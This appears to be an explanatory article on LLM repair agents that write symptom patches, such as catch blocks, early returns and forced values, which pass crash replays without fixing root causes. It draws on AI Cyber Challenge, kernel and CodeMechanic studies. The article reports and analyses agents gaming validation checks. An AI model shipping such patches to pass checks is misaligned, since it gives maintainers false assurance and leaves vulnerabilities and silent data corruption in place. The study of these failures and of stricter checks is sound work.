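# LLM-written patches that stop a crash without fixing its cause, and the tests that catch them

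## Crash reports, repair agents and what counts as a fixed bug

Automated vulnerability repair uses software to write patches for security bugs. Most recent systems rely on a large language model that works as an agent, searching code, running commands and editing files without a person guiding each step. The agent typically receives a program and an input that crashes it, and must return a change to the source code. Somebody then has to decide whether the change fixed the bug. The easiest way is to run the same input again and see whether the program still crashes.

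A patch can stop a crash by correcting the faulty logic that made it possible, or only by steering the program around the place where it crashed. The second kind, a symptom patch, leaves the fault in the program, where it can cause wrong results or a crash on some other input. Le, Shi and Xing (2026) argue in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* that a patch which stops the crash but breaks part of a feature is worse than no patch, because it gives false assurance and hides the underlying vulnerability.

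### From a crashing input to a stack trace

Many of the bugs that repair systems work on come from fuzzing. A fuzzer repeatedly runs a program on generated inputs, most of them nonsense, and keeps the ones that cause a crash. It needs a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes open-source projects. Meta, whose AutoPatchBench benchmark tests repairs of bugs found by fuzzing, reports that one dataset drawn from OSS-Fuzz holds more than 5,000 reproducible vulnerabilities from over 250 projects.

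An invented example is a program that averages temperature readings. Each input file has a header that declares the number of readings, followed by the readings. The program has room for eight.

```c
struct log { int count; double readings[8]; };

void parse(struct log *g, const char *text) {
    g->count = declared_count(text);    /* the fault */
    copy_readings(g->readings, text);   /* stores at most 8 */
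}

double mean(const struct log *g) {
    double sum = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < g->count; i++)
        sum += g->readings[i];          /* the crash */
    return sum / g->count;
}
```

The harness clears the structure, calls `parse` on the fuzzer's bytes and then calls `mean`. Eventually the fuzzer generates a file whose header declares 20 readings but which contains only three: 10, 11 and 12. `parse` stores 20 as the count, so `mean` starts adding up 20 numbers from an array with eight slots, and at the ninth it reads memory outside the array.

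This might go unnoticed on an ordinary build. C does not check array bounds, so the program could read whatever bytes come next in memory and return a meaningless average. Developers therefore fuzz programs with a sanitizer, which is extra code the compiler inserts to stop the program at the first illegal memory access and print a report. The report gives the kind of error, the memory address and a stack trace, which is the list of functions still running at that moment, innermost first. In the example, the trace consists of `mean` and the harness that called it. A real trace is longer. According to the documentation for Fuchsia, a Google operating system, developers should expect the sanitizer's or fuzzer's own error handling at the top and the fuzzing engine at the bottom. ClusterFuzz, which manages fuzzing for OSS-Fuzz and the Chromium browser, files such findings as bug reports. The template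 in Chromium's *Reproducing ClusterFuzz bugs locally* has the crash type, the address, the top stack frames and a link to a minimised crashing input.

The root cause is in `parse`, which does not appear on the trace because it had already returned when the crash happened. `parse` stores the number of readings that the header declares, when it should store the number that the file contains. The same fault can also produce a wrong result without a crash. If the header declares five readings and the file holds the same three, the program adds two empty slots to the sum, divides by five and returns 6.6 instead of 11.

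The mistake behind a crash is often outside the function that crashes. Meta explains that something can corrupt the program's state early on, and by the time the program crashes, the function responsible may no longer be running, so it won't appear on the crash stack. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in mruby, an implementation of the Ruby language, that crashes the virtual machine executing a program, although the mistake is in the compiler that prepared the program beforehand. The bug comes from SEC-bench, a set of 300 repair tasks in C and C++. In 92 of those tasks, the developers' own fix was outside the functions on the crash stack. An earlier study, cited in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026), found that roughly 60% of fixes changed a function on the stack. The stack trace is therefore a good first place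 to look, but for something like a third of bugs the fix belongs elsewhere.

### What a repair agent does

A repair agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program that lets the model use a shell and a file editor. According to Le and colleagues, the agent usually receives a written description of the bug and the project's source code from before the fix, and sometimes also the crashing input and instructions for building and testing the project. The model then works in turns until it signals that it has finished or reaches its step limit.

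On the temperature program, the agent might start by reading the sanitizer report and opening `mean`. It then searches the code for other places that use `count`, and reaches `parse` if it looks far enough. It edits a function, compiles the project and replays the crash by running the crashing input on the patched program. If the compiler reports an error or the program crashes again, the scaffold passes the message back to the model for another attempt. Once the crash is gone, the agent runs the project's tests and tries again if any fail. Wang and colleagues describe the same cycle of locating the fault, writing a patch and validating it, repeated until every check passes.

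Meta published a minimal version of the loop as a reference implementation. It extracts every function on the stack trace, gives the code to a language model and asks it to rewrite one function. Then it compiles the result and replays the crash, but does not run the project's tests. After at most five attempts it discards the conversation and starts again, up to ten times. With the model Llama 4 Maverick, 44 of the 73 patches that passed this loop did so on the first attempt. The prompt tells the model to assume that the root cause lies in one of the functions shown. That assumption is false for the temperature program, so a model that followed this instruction could not repair `parse`. Meta tried the tool only on 113 simpler bugs, each with a root cause inside a single function.

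Other systems put more work into finding the fault. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares the seven finalists of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest for autonomous repair systems. All seven followed the same basic loop, but four had a separate component that analysed the root cause before another wrote the patch. All seven gave the model the sanitizer report and a way to search the code, and four also gave it runtime information, for instance through a debugger.

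Wang and colleagues' agent, Kumushi, first fuzzes from the original crashing input for up to twelve hours to collect variants that crash through different execution paths. It records every function that runs before each crash, adds related functions found by analysing the source code, and gives the model a ranked list of twenty functions. In the temperature program, `parse` runs before every crash, so this method would at least make `parse` a candidate.

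### What a crash replay checks and what a functional test checks

Human developers also rely on crash replay. Google's instructions for projects that use OSS-Fuzz, *Reproducing OSS-Fuzz issues*, have developers verify a fix by rerunning the crashing input and checking that it no longer causes a crash. After the developer submits the fix, ClusterFuzz repeats the check and closes the issue, usually within a day.

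Some bugs crash a program only some of the time, so Le and colleagues replay each input ten times. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge ran inputs 100 times by default. Zhang and colleagues report that one of the contest's bugs appeared only on the second execution, and that systems that tried an input once discarded valid crashing inputs. Le and colleagues' script fails a patch only if the program crashes because of the vulnerability, so a patch passes if the program rejects the input with an error message. This is reasonable because rejecting a malformed file is often correct, but it means the replay does not distinguish between a rejection, a wrong answer and a right answer.

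A functional test compares the program's result with a stated expected result. For the temperature program, one such test would supply a well-formed file with the readings 10, 11 and 12 and require the answer 11. In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) likewise distinguish replaying a crashing input, which shows only whether the program crashes, from running a test, which can specify the correct behaviour.

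Suppose now that an agent adds one line at the start of `mean`:

```c
if (g->count > 8) return 0;
```

A developer who understood the file format would more likely change `parse` so that `count` holds the number of readings actually stored. The results for a file that contains 10, 11 and 12 differ as follows.

| Readings declared in the header | Original program | New line in `mean` | Corrected `parse` |
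|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 11 |
| 20 | crash | 0 | 11 |

Both patches pass the crash replay, which uses the file in the bottom row. Both also pass the functional test in the top row, as did the original program. To tell the patches apart, someone has to specify the expected result for a file with a wrong header.

### Plausible, correct and symptom patches

Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the checks available to them. In *BRIEF* (2026), a study of repair with language models, that means the project compiles and passes all the developers' available tests. For crash bugs, *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) counts a patch as plausible if the program compiles, the crash no longer occurs on replay and the functional tests pass. Readers need to know which checks were used, because a patch can be plausible under one test suite and fail a broader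 one, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out.

A correct patch removes the root cause and keeps the program's intended behaviour. It doesn't have to match the developer's patch. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches that reviewers had judged correct, in which 45 differed in their code from the developer's version and some changed a different part of the program. The intended behaviour can be hard to establish. The temperature program may have been meant to reject any file with a wrong header, in which case the right response is an error message, not 11. Evaluators can't determine this from the crash report, so they have to rely on another source, such as an existing test, the developer's fix or an expert's judgement. However, Wang and colleagues point to studies in which a significant fraction of developers' patches also failed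 to address the underlying defect.

A symptom patch prevents the observed crash but leaves the root cause in place, as the extra line in `mean` does. It is also plausible only if it passes the project's tests. If the project already had a test for files with wrong headers, the patch to `mean` would fail it and the agent would have to try again. Some plausible but incorrect patches are not symptom patches, because they remove the fault but break something else. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) mentions the loss of wanted functionality and new vulnerabilities.

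Program repair researchers knew before language models came into use that a patch could pass its tests and still be incorrect. Wu and colleagues trace the concern back more than a decade, to early studies of patches that passed the tests guiding the repair but broke the program's intended behavior.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

Some of the most useful evidence on symptom patches comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems to find and patch bugs in real open-source C and Java projects without human help. In the final, scored in the summer of 2025, seven systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 versions of such projects, and each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language-model credit, according to Zhang and colleagues. A system proved that a bug existed by submitting a crashing input, called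 a proof of vulnerability. The organisers had planted 63 bugs, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), which corrects an earlier count of 70. Systems could also score with bugs that nobody had planted on purpose, under rules that DARPA (2025) announced before the final. Kim and colleagues, who entered PATCHISLAND in the contest, call the planted bugs intended vulnerabilities and all others unintended. The unintended ones include flaws that were already in the real projects and flaws that the organisers created by accident while planting the intended ones. After the final, the organisers checked the submitted patches by hand, so a patch that stopped the crash and passed the tests could still be rejected.

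## How a patch can silence a crash and leave the fault in place

During the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, PATCHISLAND patched a crash in a Java program that reads JSON, a text format for structured data. The method it changed had been one line long. That line passed the incoming text to Gson, a JSON library, and returned the resulting object. PATCHISLAND put a catch block around it:

```java
public Data deserialize(byte[] serializedJson) {
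    try {
        return gson.fromJson(new String(serializedJson), Data.class); // the original line
    } catch (ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException e) {
        return null;                                                  // added by the patch
    }
}
```

Kim and colleagues use this patch as an example of the eleven plausible but incorrect patches their system produced in the final. They place the root cause inside `gson.fromJson()`, which the patch does not change.

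### How the exception disappears

Java checks every array access while a program runs. If an index is outside the array, the Java virtual machine throws an `ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException` and interrupts the current method. It then searches for a matching catch block, first in that method, then in its caller, and so on up the stack.

Before the patch, the exception thrown somewhere below `fromJson` passed through `deserialize`, which had no catch block, and left the harness. The contest's Java crashing inputs typically came from a fuzzer based on Jazzer, according to *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026). Team Atlanta, which built PATCHISLAND, also based its Java fuzzing on Jazzer, according to its *Jazzer+LibAFL*. Jazzer calls a harness method once for each input and reports a crash if an exception leaves that method uncaught.

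After the patch, a catch block in `deserialize` catches the exception, and the method returns `null`, Java's value for "no object". The harness then finishes normally, so the crash replay passes, but somewhere in the calls below `fromJson`, the same code still tries to read the missing array element.

What happens next depends on the code that called `deserialize`. If the caller tries to use the object, the program crashes with a `NullPointerException`, further away from the fault than before. That evidently didn't happen on the crashing input, or the patch would have failed the replay. Other callers might take `null` to mean that a record is empty, or just store it, as in this invented example:

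```java
Data patient = serializer.deserialize(bytes);
records.put(patientId, patient);
```

In the original method, the exception prevents the second line from running, so the patient's old record stays in place. After the patch, the second line runs and replaces the old record with `null`. Nothing appears in a log, so whoever later notices the missing record has no stack trace to start from.

The patch replaced an out-of-bounds exception with a wrong result, which is a particularly poor exchange in Java. In C, an access outside an array can let an attacker read or overwrite memory. Java's bounds check already prevents that, so the original exception was a controlled failure that pointed fairly close to the fault.

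### Where the code came from

Kim and colleagues do not name the project, but *ATLANTIS* (2025), a report on the same team's contest system, lists 42 bugs from the final and the outcome of each repair attempt. Only two are Java crashes from an index out of bounds, one in healthcare-data-harmonization and the other in Apache HertzBeat. The team's agents found plausible patches only for the healthcare one. The catch block was a plausible patch, so by elimination it probably belongs to that project.

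If it is right, the bug was probably unintended, because none of the 92 planted bugs in Kim and colleagues' evaluation are from that project. The program converts complex, nested data from one format to another, mainly in healthcare. AI Cyber Challenge's *Healthcare Data Harmonize* warns that vulnerabilities in it would be disastrous for the integrity and reliability of data. A conversion that returns nothing and reports no error is a failure of both integrity and reliability.

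It is also unclear whether the fault was in Gson. An application can register its own deserialiser for a type of object, which Gson then calls while parsing, according to Adobe's hosted copy of Gson's documentation. An exception from "inside `fromJson`" may therefore have started in the project's own code. The stack trace would show where it started, but Kim and colleagues print only the patch.

### Which findings a catch block hides

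The catch block intercepts only the exception type named in the crash report. If another malformed input makes the same faulty code throw a different type, the program still crashes. The block also intercepts every `ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException` from anywhere below `fromJson`, including those from bugs nobody has found yet, so Jazzer can no longer report them through this method.

Jazzer still reports some findings when the program has a broad catch block. Its bug detectors check for dangerous operations, such as running a system command taken from the input. A detector records its finding when the operation happens, and Jazzer reports it after the harness returns, even if the program has caught the accompanying exception. A catch block also can't intercept timeouts, because they are not exceptions.

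An agent that relied on ordinary catch blocks could have silenced perhaps five of the 17 Java bugs listed in *ATLANTIS*. Those five are ordinary exceptions: a null pointer, a badly formed number, two bad indices and an exception wrapped in another. Five more are the kind that detectors report: three file path traversals, a remote lookup and a command injection. The remaining seven are timeouts or serious errors such as stack overflow and memory exhaustion. Java keeps such errors in a separate category that `catch (Exception e)` does not cover.

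A broad enough handler could also cause the repair system to dismiss an unrelated bug. PATCHISLAND replays each new crashing input against the patches it already has. If one of them stops the crash, the system treats the input as a duplicate and doesn't attempt another repair. In the final, the incorrect patches stopped the crashes from three further inputs. Kim and colleagues inspected these inputs by hand and found that all three were true duplicates.

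PATCHISLAND did fix the cause of a crash in a JSON parser in shadowsocks-libev, a network proxy written in C. When the parser reads the letter "t", it checks that enough text remains for the keyword `true`. The limit in the check was one too low, so the parser could read past the end of its input. PATCHISLAND raised the limit and corrected the same mistake in the checks for `false` and `null`, which the crashing input had not exercised. Stopping the crash with a guard higher up in the program would have left all three checks wrong.

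### Early returns, null guards and forced values in C

C has no exceptions, so a symptom patch in C has to change the path of execution or the data. The extra line in the temperature program, `if (g->count > 8) return 0;`, is an early return. An agent could also force the bad value into the valid range:

```c
if (g->count > 8) g->count = 8;
```

For the file that declares 20 readings and contains 10, 11 and 12, the program now averages the three readings with five empty slots and returns 4.125 instead of 11. A user might question an average of 0, but 4.125 looks like a real measurement.

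A null guard skips an operation if a pointer is missing. In the following invented example from a device driver, the program used to crash because some other function had failed to create the queue:

```c
int start_device(struct device *d)
{
    mutex_lock(&d->lock);
    if (!d->queue)
        return 0;                /* added by the patch */
    submit_work(d->queue);       /* the crash */
    mutex_unlock(&d->lock);
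    return 0;
}
```

Functions in the Linux kernel conventionally return 0 for success and a negative number for an error, so this function's caller would proceed as if the device had started. The new line also returns without releasing the lock, so the next attempt to start the device will wait forever. A better guard would release the lock and return an error code, but the queue would still be missing.

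An agent can even silence a crash without touching the program that people use. *CodeMechanic* (Zheng, Galanopoulou and colleagues, 2026) shows a patch for a memory error in a video decoding library. The repair agent PatchAgent had blamed the fuzzing harness and changed how the harness sized its buffers. The crashing input no longer caused the error under the fuzzer, but the library was unchanged.

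### Linux kernel bugs in Live-kBench

*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of repair agents on kernel crashes and introduces a benchmark for it called Live-kBench. The bugs come from Syzbot, an automated service that continuously fuzzes the latest Linux kernel and sends its findings to the developers' mailing list. Every week a program collects the new bugs, tries up to five times to reproduce each crash and keeps the ones it can trigger reliably. The first release has 534 bugs from 70 parts of the kernel, reported between April 2024 and December 2025. The developers' fixes averaged about 17 lines.

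An agent receives the crash report, the crashing input and the kernel source, which has more than 20 million lines. It can call a tool that compiles the patched kernel and replays the crash five times. The tool reports that the crash is gone, that it still happens (with the new stack trace) or that the code does not compile. A call takes about 19 minutes on average, and the agents in the main experiment made between one and two calls per attempt.

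Huang and colleagues then replayed each crash 25 times on the patched kernel to see whether the patch had stopped it. Five replays would have missed some failures, since 285 of 5,340 patches by one agent passed the first five and failed a later one. The researchers also had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, compare each patch with the developers' fix nine times, and they took the majority verdict. A patch counted as equivalent to the fix only if the two had the same structure and logic, apart from variable names.

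With a simple agent and a budget of $5.60 per bug, the results for three models from late 2025 were as follows.

| Model | Crash stopped | Equivalent to the developers' fix |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.2% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.2% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.6% | 8.2% |

The other 54% of Claude Opus 4.5's patches were not necessarily symptom patches, because a correct patch does not count as equivalent if its structure differs from the developers' fix. Huang and colleagues treat the two figures, 20% and 74%, as lower and upper limits on the share of valid patches. The lower limit also depends on the model that compared the patches. On 79 patches that people had already judged, the model agreed with them on 71, wrongly accepted three and wrongly rejected five. The range is too wide to show how common symptom patches are. The 74% is not a repair rate, since it includes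 every patch that merely avoids the crash.

Changing the agent made little difference. Huang and colleagues ran three agents with Gemini 3 Pro and no spending limit. Each stopped 72% to 75% of the crashes and matched the developers' fix for about 15% of the bugs.

#### Three ways to stop a kernel crash without repairing it

Huang and colleagues describe three recurring patterns among patches that stopped the crash but differed from the developers' fix. They do not report how often each occurred.

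- **Amputation or early return.** The patch steers execution around the assertion or sanitizer check that reported the bug.
- **Silent error.** The patch sets a variable to a valid value where the function should have returned an error code.
- **Non-coherent hotfix.** The patch deals with the crash but leaves other data, or the related error handling, in an inconsistent state.

The forced value in the temperature program is a silent error. The null guard in the device driver is an early return, and it is also a non-coherent hotfix because it never releases the lock.

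An experiment by Huang and colleagues gives indirect evidence that a real share of LLM-written patches stop a crash without fixing its cause. They tested Gemini 3 Pro with and without a tool that replays the crash. The tool raised the share of crashes stopped from 58.1% to 75.0%, but the share of patches equivalent to the developers' fix rose only from 15.0% to 15.3%, and the agent was no better at finding the functions that the developers had changed. Huang and colleagues conclude that some of the additional patches only suppress the crash. That seems likely, although a few of them could be valid repairs that the strict comparison missed.

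In the other experiment, Huang and colleagues told the agent which files the developers had changed. The share of crashes it stopped fell from 75.0% to 69.4%, but the share of equivalent patches rose from 15.3% to 17.2%. They interpret this as a sign of less suppression. An agent confined to the right files has fewer places to put a guard, which would explain both changes. But the increase is only about ten bugs, and naming the files gives away part of the answer.

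With Gemini 3 Pro, the agent made ten attempts at each bug, and for 52 bugs the program still crashed after every attempt. In some cases the agent had repaired part of a component, and the crashing input then caused a different crash in the same component. In others, the patch removed the original crash, and the program kept running until it hit an older, separate bug. A good repair can therefore fail a crash replay that an early return would pass by skipping the whole operation.

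#### Bugs from before and after the training cutoff

A language model may have seen the developers' fix during training and could then reproduce it without working out the cause. To test for this, Huang and colleagues split the bugs into 218 that developers had fixed by the end of January 2025, the published knowledge cutoff of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 316 fixed later.

| Measure | Fixed before the cutoff | Fixed after the cutoff |
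|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro: crash stopped, average attempt | 77.8% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro: equivalent, average attempt | 16.7% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro: equivalent in at least one of ten attempts | 33.0% | 26.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5: crash stopped, average attempt | 67.9% | 61.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5: equivalent, average attempt | 13.3% | 11.3% |

Both models did better on the older bugs, by up to 25% in relative terms according to Huang and colleagues. That figure refers to the third row, where the gap is 6.8 percentage points.

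They checked whether the older bugs were simply easier and found the two groups broadly similar. Fixes of up to five lines made up 42% of the older group and 47% of the newer one, and most parts of the kernel appeared in both. But with groups of 218 and 316 bugs, chance could also produce the differences in results. Even the 6.8-point difference is only about 1.7 standard errors, short of the two that researchers usually look for. Both models show the same pattern, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they worked on the same bugs. Memorised fixes remain a plausible explanation. If it is correct, benchmarks made of older bugs overstate how often agents repair the cause.

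### When stopping the crash is reasonable

Developers sometimes have good reason to suppress a crash, such as when the fault is in somebody else's code. If the bad array access was in Gson, the maintainers of the healthcare program could not correct it in their own repository. They could report the bug and catch the exception where they call the library until a new version came out.

Even then, `null` would be a questionable choice. Gson has its own exception for JSON that it cannot parse, `JsonParseException`, and the example deserialiser in the documentation declares it. The handler could have converted one exception into the other:

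```java
} catch (ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException e) {
    throw new JsonParseException("unreadable record", e);
}
```

If the patch instead threw a `JsonParseException` with the original exception attached, callers that already handle unreadable JSON would handle this case too, and the original exception would still be available for debugging. But this patch might fail the crash replay, because Jazzer reports any exception that leaves the harness. It would pass only if the harness catches `JsonParseException` as a normal response to bad input. Otherwise, an agent that relies on the replay will see that it accepts returning `null` but rejects raising a proper error.

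An early return can also be the correct repair. If a function is documented to return an error value for malformed input, and it crashes because it lacks the necessary check, then adding the check and returning that value removes the root cause. The code may look just like a patch that only stops the crash. To tell the two apart, a reviewer has to know what the function is supposed to return and whether its callers handle the error value.

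### CodeMechanic and the case for a stopgap

Zheng and colleagues defend a third kind of suppression, a guard that everyone involved knows is temporary. They note that fuzzers find bugs faster than developers can fix them, and that the Linux kernel alone has around 1,500 unresolved Syzbot reports. Until a memory error is repaired, an attacker may use it to take over the program, and Zheng and colleagues would rather have the program stop.

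Their system, CodeMechanic, handles accesses outside the bounds of a block of memory. It uses a language model to find three things: the pointer that the program was about to follow, and the start and end of the memory block that the pointer should stay within. It then inserts a check directly before the access. The access is illegal if

`ptr < buf_begin || ptr + sizeof(*ptr) > buf_end`

where the sum counts in bytes. In words, the program must not read before the start of the block, and the item it reads must not extend past the end. If the condition is true, the program exits. Applied to the temperature program, the guard would look like this:

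```c
for (int i = 0; i < g->count; i++) {
    if (&g->readings[i] < g->readings ||
        &g->readings[i] + 1 > g->readings + 8)
        exit(0);                       /* stop before the illegal read */
    sum += g->readings[i];
}
```

For the file that declares 20 readings, the program now stops at the ninth and returns no average. It still returns 6.6 for the file that declares five readings but contains three, because the fault in `parse` remains. The guard only prevents the illegal access, which is all Zheng and colleagues require of it.

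In this design, the language model proposes a pointer and a memory block, but it may not rewrite functions or choose where the patch goes. CodeMechanic pauses the program at the crash in a debugger and compares the proposed pointer and block with the sanitizer's records, where these are available. It generates the guard only after they pass. If the result does not compile, the model gets the error message and tries again.

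#### What the audit found

Zheng and colleagues tested CodeMechanic on 101 bugs from ARVO, a collection of reproducible OSS-Fuzz vulnerabilities, and compared it with PatchAgent and San2Patch, two agents that are allowed to change any code. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, and had five attempts at each bug. ARVO lacks comprehensive functional tests, so they counted a patch as plausible if it passed the crash replay. They then read every plausible patch and compared it with the developers' fix.

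| System | Passed the crash replay | Broke intended behaviour | Functionally equivalent to the developers' fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMechanic | 51 | 17 | 17 |
| PatchAgent | 36 | 13 | 5 |
| San2Patch | 45 | 28 | 4 |

Some of the equivalent patches have harmless extra checks. The patches in neither of the last two columns blocked the reported access without doing everything the developers' fix did. Among these, four by PatchAgent and six by San2Patch silently discarded or shortened malformed input, while CodeMechanic's guards stopped the program.

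For 17 of the 101 bugs, a check at the crash site did the same job as the developers' repair. The position of a patch is therefore a weak guide to its quality. Some crashes happen because a check is missing at that point, and adding it is the right fix.

The figures give less support to the claim that guards are safe to deploy without review. A third of CodeMechanic's plausible patches broke intended behaviour, about the same share as PatchAgent's 36%. San2Patch did much worse, at 62%. Restricting the form of the patch seems to have changed the kind of mistake more than the number.

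One common mistake was setting the boundary too tight. In one case CodeMechanic placed the end of the block at the element the program was about to read, so the guard fired on valid input. Users would notice this quickly, because the program would keep stopping. More dangerously, the model sometimes copied a memory address from the debugging session into the guard as a fixed number. The crash replay passed, but addresses can change between runs, so the guard may fail in other runs and leave the bug exploitable. Zheng and colleagues say that guards containing such constants need human review.

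CodeMechanic also failed to produce a plausible patch for half of the bugs, usually because it could not work out where the memory block began and ended. The relevant definition is often far away in the program, as root causes often are. A stronger model might do better at this step.

#### Conditions for using a guard

If a patch stops the program, anyone who can send the crashing input can still shut it down, and can do so again after every restart. That may be unacceptable for a service that people depend on. Zheng and colleagues accept it because the alternative in their setting is a memory error that may let an attacker run code. This reasoning does not justify the Java catch block. Java had already prevented the illegal access, so that danger did not exist, and the patched program continues with a missing object instead of stopping.

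A stopgap also needs to report when it has been triggered. The guards in *CodeMechanic* call `exit(0)`, and an exit status of 0 conventionally means success. A script that runs the temperature program on thousands of files could therefore miss the files that triggered the guard. A non-zero status and a line in the log would avoid this with almost no extra work.

ClusterFuzz closes an issue automatically once the crashing input no longer causes a crash, so a developer who adds a guard as a temporary measure needs a separate report to track the remaining fault.

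## Why repair agents stop at such patches

Most repair systems stop at the first patch that passes the available checks, even if a few more attempts would have produced a better one. The share of symptom patches in their output therefore depends on how often the agent writes them and how often the checks reject them.

### The first patch to pass

Suppose each attempt has a probability *c* of producing a correct patch and a probability *s* of producing a symptom patch. All other attempts fail, for instance because the code does not compile. The checks accept every correct patch and reject a symptom patch with probability *d*. Any given attempt then ends the loop with probability c + s(1 − d), and the share of symptom patches among the accepted ones is

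`s(1 − d) / (c + s(1 − d))`

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of an agent's patches fix the cause of a crash, 20% stop the crash without fixing its cause, and the rest fail to stop it. Replaying the crash accepts the first two kinds, so if it is the only check, 40% of accepted patches (0.2 / 0.5) are symptom patches. If a stricter check rejects nine in ten symptom patches and still accepts every correct one, that share falls to about 6% (0.02 / 0.32).

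The formula does not include the number of attempts because, for any one bug, extra attempts make an accepted patch more likely without changing the odds that it is a symptom patch. Extra attempts do the most harm on bugs the agent cannot repair, where c = 0 and every accepted patch is a symptom patch. With s = 0.2 and only a crash replay, ten attempts produce an accepted patch for such a bug 89% of the time. With the stricter check, they do so 18% of the time. A system with a generous retry limit can therefore have a high reported success rate partly because it eventually stops the crashes caused by bugs it cannot fix.

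In practice, each failed attempt influences the next, because the agent sees why it failed. If the program still crashes, the most direct response is to add a guard at the crash site. This would explain why, in the kernel experiment by Huang and colleagues, a crash replay tool helped the agent stop many more crashes but hardly ever helped it match the developers' fix.

### Races between agents

Running several agents at once adds a second selection effect, because the fastest agent tends to win. Kim and colleagues noticed this while developing PATCHISLAND. Some of their agents worked quickly but tended to delete functions or return early, and their patches passed in projects with few functional tests. When all the agents ran in parallel and the system kept the first patch that passed, the fast, low-quality agents dominated. For example, an agent that needed twenty minutes to trace the root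 cause would lose to one that added a guard in five.

They responded by putting the agents in a fixed order, based on how likely each had been to write correct patches during development. Each worker process starts with its highest-ranked agent and moves to the next only if that one fails. Several workers still run in parallel, using models from different providers so that one provider's rate limit cannot stop them all, and the system still accepts the first patch that passes. On 92 planted bugs, the top-priority agent accounted for 91% of the successes.

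This shows that experienced designers saw the problem and changed their system because of it, but not how large the problem was. Kim and colleagues do not count the fast agents' bad patches, and they compare scheduling methods on time and cost, not correctness. Their success figures do not show how many patches were bad either, because a plausible patch that deletes a function counts as much as one that repairs it. Over five runs, each of five agents found a plausible patch for between 72 and 84 of the 92 bugs. One agent, Vincent, first works out what properties the code should have, to avoid superficial fixes. It patched 83 bugs, and two agents without that step each patched 84.

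Kim and colleagues decided against collecting several candidate patches and having a language model choose the best, because a failure in that central step could halt the whole system. The ordering was a compromise, and PATCHISLAND still submitted some incorrect patches in the final.

### What the finalists checked before submitting

All seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge compiled each patch and replayed at least one crashing input. The table shows what else they did, according to Zhang and colleagues.

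| Team | Crashing inputs replayed before submission | Project tests | Separate root-cause analysis | Language model as judge | Fuzzing after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | all | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Trail of Bits | several | yes | yes | no | no |
| Theori | all | yes | yes | no | no |
| Fuzzing Brain | several | yes | no | some patches | yes |
| Shellphish | all | yes | yes | yes | yes |
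| 42-b3yond-6ug | all | no | no | no | no |
| Lacrosse | one | yes | no | no | no |

Team Atlanta's judge assessed whether a patch addressed the root cause and followed the planned repair. Shellphish's judge looked for patches that were superficial, easy to bypass or harmful elsewhere. Fuzzing Brain used a judge only for patches it had written without a crashing input. Separate root-cause analysis happens before the patch exists, so it can raise *c* but does not reject any patches. An agent may also find the right function and still put its patch at the crash site. None of the checks in the table compares the program's result on the crashing input with a stated correct result.

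The stopping rules differed too. Team Atlanta's system stopped when any agent produced a patch that passed. Shellphish collected all the candidates, ranked them and waited at least an hour before submitting, mainly to avoid sending several patches for the same bug.

The teams' accuracy scores are a poor measure of symptom patches because the contest's rules counted redundant patches as inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues report that 100% of Shellphish's patches were accurate, 83.8% of Team Atlanta's, 79.2% of Trail of Bits', 31.7% of Theori's and 23.3% of Fuzzing Brain's. The more accurate teams tended to replay several crashing inputs, fuzz the patched program or have a model reflect on the patch, but Fuzzing Brain also fuzzed its patches and had the lowest accuracy of the five. Its errors and Theori's came mostly in bursts on one or two projects, probably because the systems generated patches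 in parallel without removing duplicates. Shellphish's perfect score may partly reflect which bugs it happened to patch.

Removing duplicate patches can favour symptom patches. Four teams looked for the smallest set of patches that stopped all known crashes, and a broad exception handler can do well by that standard. The organisers partly guarded against this by preferring the narrower patch when two covered the same vulnerability.

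#### What the scoring rewarded

The contest rewarded speed, but not enough to explain skipping a quick check. A correct patch earned six points if a team submitted it immediately and three at the deadline, six or twelve hours later. In a six-hour task, five more minutes of testing lowered a patch's score by about 0.04 points. The extra testing would raise a team's expected score if it turned one wrong patch in fifty into a correct one.

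Teams gained little by holding back a doubtful patch. The organisers multiplied a team's score on each task by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where *r* is the share of its submissions that were accurate. At 90% accuracy the penalty was negligible, and even at 50% it was only about 6%. They kept the penalty small to encourage experiments. The risk was greater if a team also submitted a "bundle" linking the patch to its crashing input, because an error in the bundle turned its points into a penalty. Seven of the eight incorrect bundles in the final failed because the patch was wrong.

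### Agents that decide when they are finished

In a general coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, the model decides when to stop. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* compares Claude Code with three kinds of specialised repair system on 19 Java bugs from the AI Cyber Challenge. Each system received the crashing input, the project's tests and the code change that introduced the bug.

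| System | With GPT-5 | With Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence of steps | 12 | 10 |
| Single agent | 12 | 13 |
| Several specialised agents | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Code | – | 16 |

In the study, these patches count as correct, but they only had to pass the crash replay and the project's tests, which makes them plausible patches. So the table does not show which design produces the fewest symptom patches. With only 19 bugs, the gap between 16 and 13 could also easily be due to chance.

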